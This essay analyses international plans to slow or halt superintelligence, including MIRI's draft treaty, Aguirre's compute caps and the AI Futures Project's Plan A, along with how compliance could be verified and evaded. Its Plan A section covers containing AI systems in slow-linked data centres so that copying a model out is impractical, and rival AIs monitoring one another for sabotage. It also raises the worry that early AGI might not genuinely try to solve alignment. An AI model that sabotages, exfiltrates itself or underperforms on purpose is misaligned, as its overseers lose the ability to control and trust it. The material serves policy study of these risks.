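allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Guterres argued that the UN alone has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world has a seat. But the Assembly gives a country of 100,000 people the same vote as India, and many of its governments don't answer to their own citizens.

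A worse problem with MAGIC and the Intelsat model is that whoever controlled the only AGI project might soon have more power than any government has ever had, and the other members' votes could become worthless. Goertzel's AI Nanny raised the same fear. Dividing the model weights between countries would help, but only while no country could seize or copy the other countries' shares.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore favours citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people drawn by lot hear from experts, discuss an issue at length and make recommendations. A vote of researchers or companies would probably be biased towards building AGI. A global citizens' assembly on AI would avoid that bias, because most of its members would have no shares in an AI company and no career in the field.

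Each country's share of votes or seats varies greatly between institutions. America has one vote out of 193 in the General Assembly, or about 0.5%. In an assembly drawn by lot from the world's population, Americans would get about 4% of the seats and Chinese people about 17%. Forethought's project would give America a 52% share. America's cooperation matters most, but the fairer arrangements give it the least influence, so it is likely to ignore them.

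Earlier assemblies suggest that this is a serious limitation. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lot discussed climate change ahead of that year's UN conference, with little visible effect on the negotiations. France had held a climate convention of 150 citizens shortly before. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered, but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly could still help with questions that experts have no special right to answer, such as how much risk of extinction is acceptable in exchange for curing diseases sooner. Its answer would carry more weight if governments promised beforehand to respond publicly.

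### The work left for a scientific society

Learned societies helped create the IPCC. In 1985 their international federation and two UN agencies organised a meeting of climate scientists in Villach, Austria. The scientists, who attended as individuals, warned of serious warming and suggested that governments consider a treaty. Three years later governments took over the process by setting up the IPCC, partly because some of them, including the American government, wanted more control over who gave the advice.

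An AGI society could have a similar influence, particularly on definitions. Nuclear inspectors can use a figure like 8 kilograms of plutonium because physicists can calculate roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AGI, and the AGI Society found no accepted test when it examined the claims about Astra. Researchers could develop and debate such tests now, before a government has a reason to prefer one that its own companies would pass. They could also draft the incident categories that the channel between the United States and China still lacks.

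A society can suggest experts for official panels and check the panels' reports against evidence that governments would rather leave out. It could also bring American and Chinese researchers together when their governments aren't talking, as Pugwash did for nuclear scientists. But companies hold most of the evidence and governments control access to the data centres, so a society would need both to cooperate before it could inspect anything.

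## A treaty to halt superintelligence, and how it would be checked

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty that would forbid governments and companies from trying to build a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts anyone can yet do safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has 15 articles, many modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. People could keep using existing AI systems, but nobody could train much better ones. MIRI thinks the treaty would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but admits that they don't yet want to.

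### Who would join

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council on which each had a veto. They could admit other powerful states to the council and would try to bring every country into the treaty. A technical body under the council would set the detailed rules. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

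MIRI estimates that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China paused together, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft treaty therefore encourages other countries to join by letting only members own large numbers of AI chips or buy the machines that make them.

Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets inspectors in.

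### Limits on training

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

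The ceiling is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A low ceiling also leaves some room for training methods to improve. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have, as it made America and other powers scrap dozens of warships.

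### The 16-chip rule

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared site. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and would count broken ones as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

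Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. MIRI also chose the number to make illegal training impractically slow. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that suits AI training. If the chips spend half their capacity on useful work, 16 of them manage

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

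At that speed, 10²² operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the banned level of 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The table shows the same calculation for larger clusters, along with MIRI's view of how easily governments could find them.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Difficult |
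| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Fairly difficult |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easily |

The rule is weakest in the middle of this range. A thousand hidden chips could reach the banned level in under two weeks, and MIRI isn't sure anyone would find them.

### Why limits on computing power would fail on their own

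The two-year figure also assumes that training methods do not improve. If they improve threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which MIRI thinks may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments could see a steady decline coming and adjust the limits, but a jump might give them no warning. An entirely different approach to AI might also need very little computing power.

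The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would sort sensitive research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work.

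MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Its main precedent for doing so anyway is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made most information about designing nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it.

These clauses would restrict the research that the AGI Society exists to promote. Avoiding neural networks wouldn't exempt the Society, because the draft also allows restrictions on brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and older symbolic methods if any of them seems likely to lead to superintelligence. The Society's journal editors and conference organizers would need to know which papers the technical body considered safe.

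### Violators and countries that leave

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But under the current draft, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so America or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Unlike Baruch's plan, MIRI's draft keeps a veto, which makes the treaty easier for both countries to sign but harder to enforce against either.

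Each of the two would rely heavily on its own intelligence services instead. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring. They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum.

If there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions", such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. A member that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

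A country could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build a superintelligence would hardly do this willingly, so the clause depends on the threat of force. MIRI mentions a stronger option, giving America and China each a switch that could permanently disable the other's clusters.

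The treaty would have no expiry date, and its restrictions could last decades. MIRI suggests ending them once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments can control misuse.

### Aguirre's caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher ceiling in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. In *Chapter 8*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they should manage. He argues that prohibitions must be international because a company can avoid a local one by moving.

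His essay proposes caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's. The running cap is roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. It still allows a very capable AI but limits how fast it can think or how many copies can work together.

A cap of 10²⁷ operations would disrupt the industry far less than MIRI's, but it would give less protection. If methods improved by a factor of 3 each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of today's 10²⁷ runs in a little over six years. A run at the cap would be correspondingly more capable, so someone would have to keep lowering the cap.

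### The plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 it published "Plan A", a scenario in which America and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, and says that in it superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

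Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but doesn't speak for the group, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. In the late 2020s, America and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each country can audit.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train better models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
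4. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.
5. In about 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give them the final say over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons. The systems then start an intelligence explosion, or wait if they think that would be safer.

MIRI would halt development before AI could automate AI research, whereas the AI Futures Project would deliberately go past that point. MIRI objects that early AGI might be unable to solve alignment quickly, or might not be trying to. Plan A would confine the systems in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from rival companies and countries would watch for sabotage. Alexander accepts that these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, and the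 plan's biggest gamble is that they would contain the equivalent of a million geniuses.

| | MIRI's draft | Aguirre | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Up to 10²⁴ operations | Up to 10²⁷ operations | Up to a rising ceiling on capability |
| **Most capable AI allowed** | Roughly today's | Strong general systems, short of a runaway | About the level of the best human minds |
| **Duration** | Until safe, possibly decades | No fixed term | Until about 2040 |

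The AI Futures Project sets a date because it doesn't expect a halt to last. According to Alexander, the greatest danger of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years. Hidden chips and better technology would also erode a halt, and a world without advanced AI would still face pandemics and nuclear war.

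MIRI and the AI Futures Project could both be right. Alignment could take longer to solve than any treaty is likely to last, in which case neither plan would be enough.

### What inspectors could see

Frontier training is visible because it takes so many specialised chips. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can see buildings of that size, and electricity companies know who uses that much power. Sixteen chips would be much harder to detect this way, because they need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a fast home charger for an electric car uses.

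The supply chain is also narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to cover that too. The AI Futures Project estimates that America and China could account for 98.5% of existing chips by combining sales records with the search for large data centres.

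Inspectors inside a data centre would then have to distinguish training from the ordinary running of a finished model. They could use several kinds of evidence:

- **Network traffic.** Training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. Inspectors could record the traffic, or fit slow cables that make large-scale training impractical.
- **Power and heat.** Sensors could show whether the chips were working harder than the owner claimed.
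- **Repeated calculations.** The owner would declare what each chip had done, and inspectors would rerun a random sample. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 of them would expose at least one with a probability of 95%.
- **Records kept by the chips.** A chip could log its own activity in a form that its owner couldn't alter.

The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors to watch nuclear sites, so continuous monitoring of this kind isn't new. But inspectors checking AI development would be watching for a calculation, which leaves no residue like the traces of uranium that nuclear inspectors look for.

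Chips could also enforce some rules themselves. Aguirre compares this to the security hardware in phones, which can make a stolen phone useless. An AI chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Its reply to a coded signal could also show roughly where it is. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

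Today's chips aren't secure enough for this. MIRI relies on an estimate that developing mechanisms a capable government couldn't secretly defeat would take two to five years, while Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two. Until the mechanisms were ready, MIRI would station inspectors where the chips are or have the chips switched off.

Other uses of AI may never be checkable in this way. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons would face severe political obstacles. Harack is more hopeful elsewhere, arguing that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security.

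### What would escape them

A country that hid 1.5% of its one million H100s would have 15,000 secret chips, enough to exceed MIRI's limit on training compute in about 19 hours. The AI Futures Project can tolerate this because it estimates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is shaky, since the group says in *additional research for plan a* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

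A violator could also link many small clusters over the internet. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's blog, reports that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world. This is reassuring for Plan A but less so for MIRI's treaty, because if a frontier run takes about 10²⁷ operations, 0.1% of it is 10²⁴, the level at which MIRI's ban begins.

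Secret research would be even harder to detect, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it. MIRI proposes that inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with that many. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them could develop a new method.

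The largest gap may be the use of existing models. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger scale, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating systems, and AI that improves itself. A limit on training mainly blocks the first. Genewein and colleagues also conservatively estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls by a factor of at least 4 each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Even if nobody trained a better model, people could afford to run far larger groups of the current ones.

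MIRI's proposed treaty left most uses of existing models unrestricted because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption is much weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. MIRI says that once AI can substantially automate its own development, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Inspectors would then need to know what people were using models for, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a data centre is training one.

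### Would governments agree?

MIRI doesn't claim that its treaty could pass today. It suggests starting with hotlines, declarations of large data centres and advance notice of big training runs, and adding binding limits later. The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept a deal because it is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie than a loss.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A has an alarmed president simply reorganise the American industry, even though private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear the owners' claims. Friedman also thinks the plan underestimates how much AI could strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China. Alexander partly concedes the objection about America, since the scenario assumes an America that makes only good choices.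 Plan A is therefore better evidence of what a deal could contain than of whether anyone will make one.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research group, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This would give a later president the option of a treaty without committing anyone to one now.

### Cost, surveillance and war

MIRI accepts that its treaty would give up useful AI, America's technological lead and a lot of investors' money. It argues that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these losses, because regulators in other industries spend heavily to prevent much smaller risks.

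The AI Futures Project says the economy would still grow quickly under its slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports his view that the economy could still double every year. In the scenario, each American's yearly share of the proceeds rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the group too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would hold up even if the economic gains were much smaller. That seems right, because the case for delay depends on the danger, not on how large those gains are.

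Critics also fear that governments would use the monitoring to spy on their citizens. The post on Alexander's blog answers that the rules cover specialised chips, not phones and laptops. This is true only while dangerous training needs specialised chips. If methods keep improving, governments will eventually have to watch either the researchers improving them or everybody's computers. MIRI chose to watch the researchers, while the AI Futures Project hopes to finish before governments have to choose.

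MIRI admits that a government could abuse these powers, but thinks the present course is worse for freedom, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. It suggests keeping the powers narrow and sharing control of them between countries. Those safeguards would be weakest in countries whose courts can't overrule the government, such as China, which would be one of the two countries in charge.

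The clause on protective actions is the most dangerous part of the draft. MIRI replies that leaders who understood the threat would use force anyway, and that stating the conditions in advance should make attacks rarer and more limited. But MIRI's examples are attacks on Iraq and on Iran's nuclear programme, and neither country had nuclear weapons. An air strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat is credible mainly against weaker states. An attacker would also judge the evidence for itself, and the Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. If the attacker was a council member, it could presumably block any finding against itself.

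### Where the treaty would need researchers

The technical body would need people who understand AI research in detail. It would have to decide which papers described harmless applications and which described steps towards superintelligence, and keep the list of approved training methods up to date. The body would be Yampolskiy's review board with legal force, and would have the same difficulty recognising dangerous work early. A society with members from several schools of AI would be more likely to notice a promising new approach than one devoted entirely to neural networks.

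Researchers could also test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits were still low enough, and try to break the monitoring devices before governments relied on them. Neither America nor China would trust equipment that only the other had tested, so a scientific society could let specialists from both countries attack the same open design and publish what they found.

The society could also find work for people whose research the treaty ended. In 1994, governments founded the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers would have many more alternatives, and a society could direct them towards alignment or permitted applications. It would also know which researchers had dropped out of sight, which would be useful to inspectors. But if members suspected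 that the society was reporting on them, those with something to hide would stop coming.
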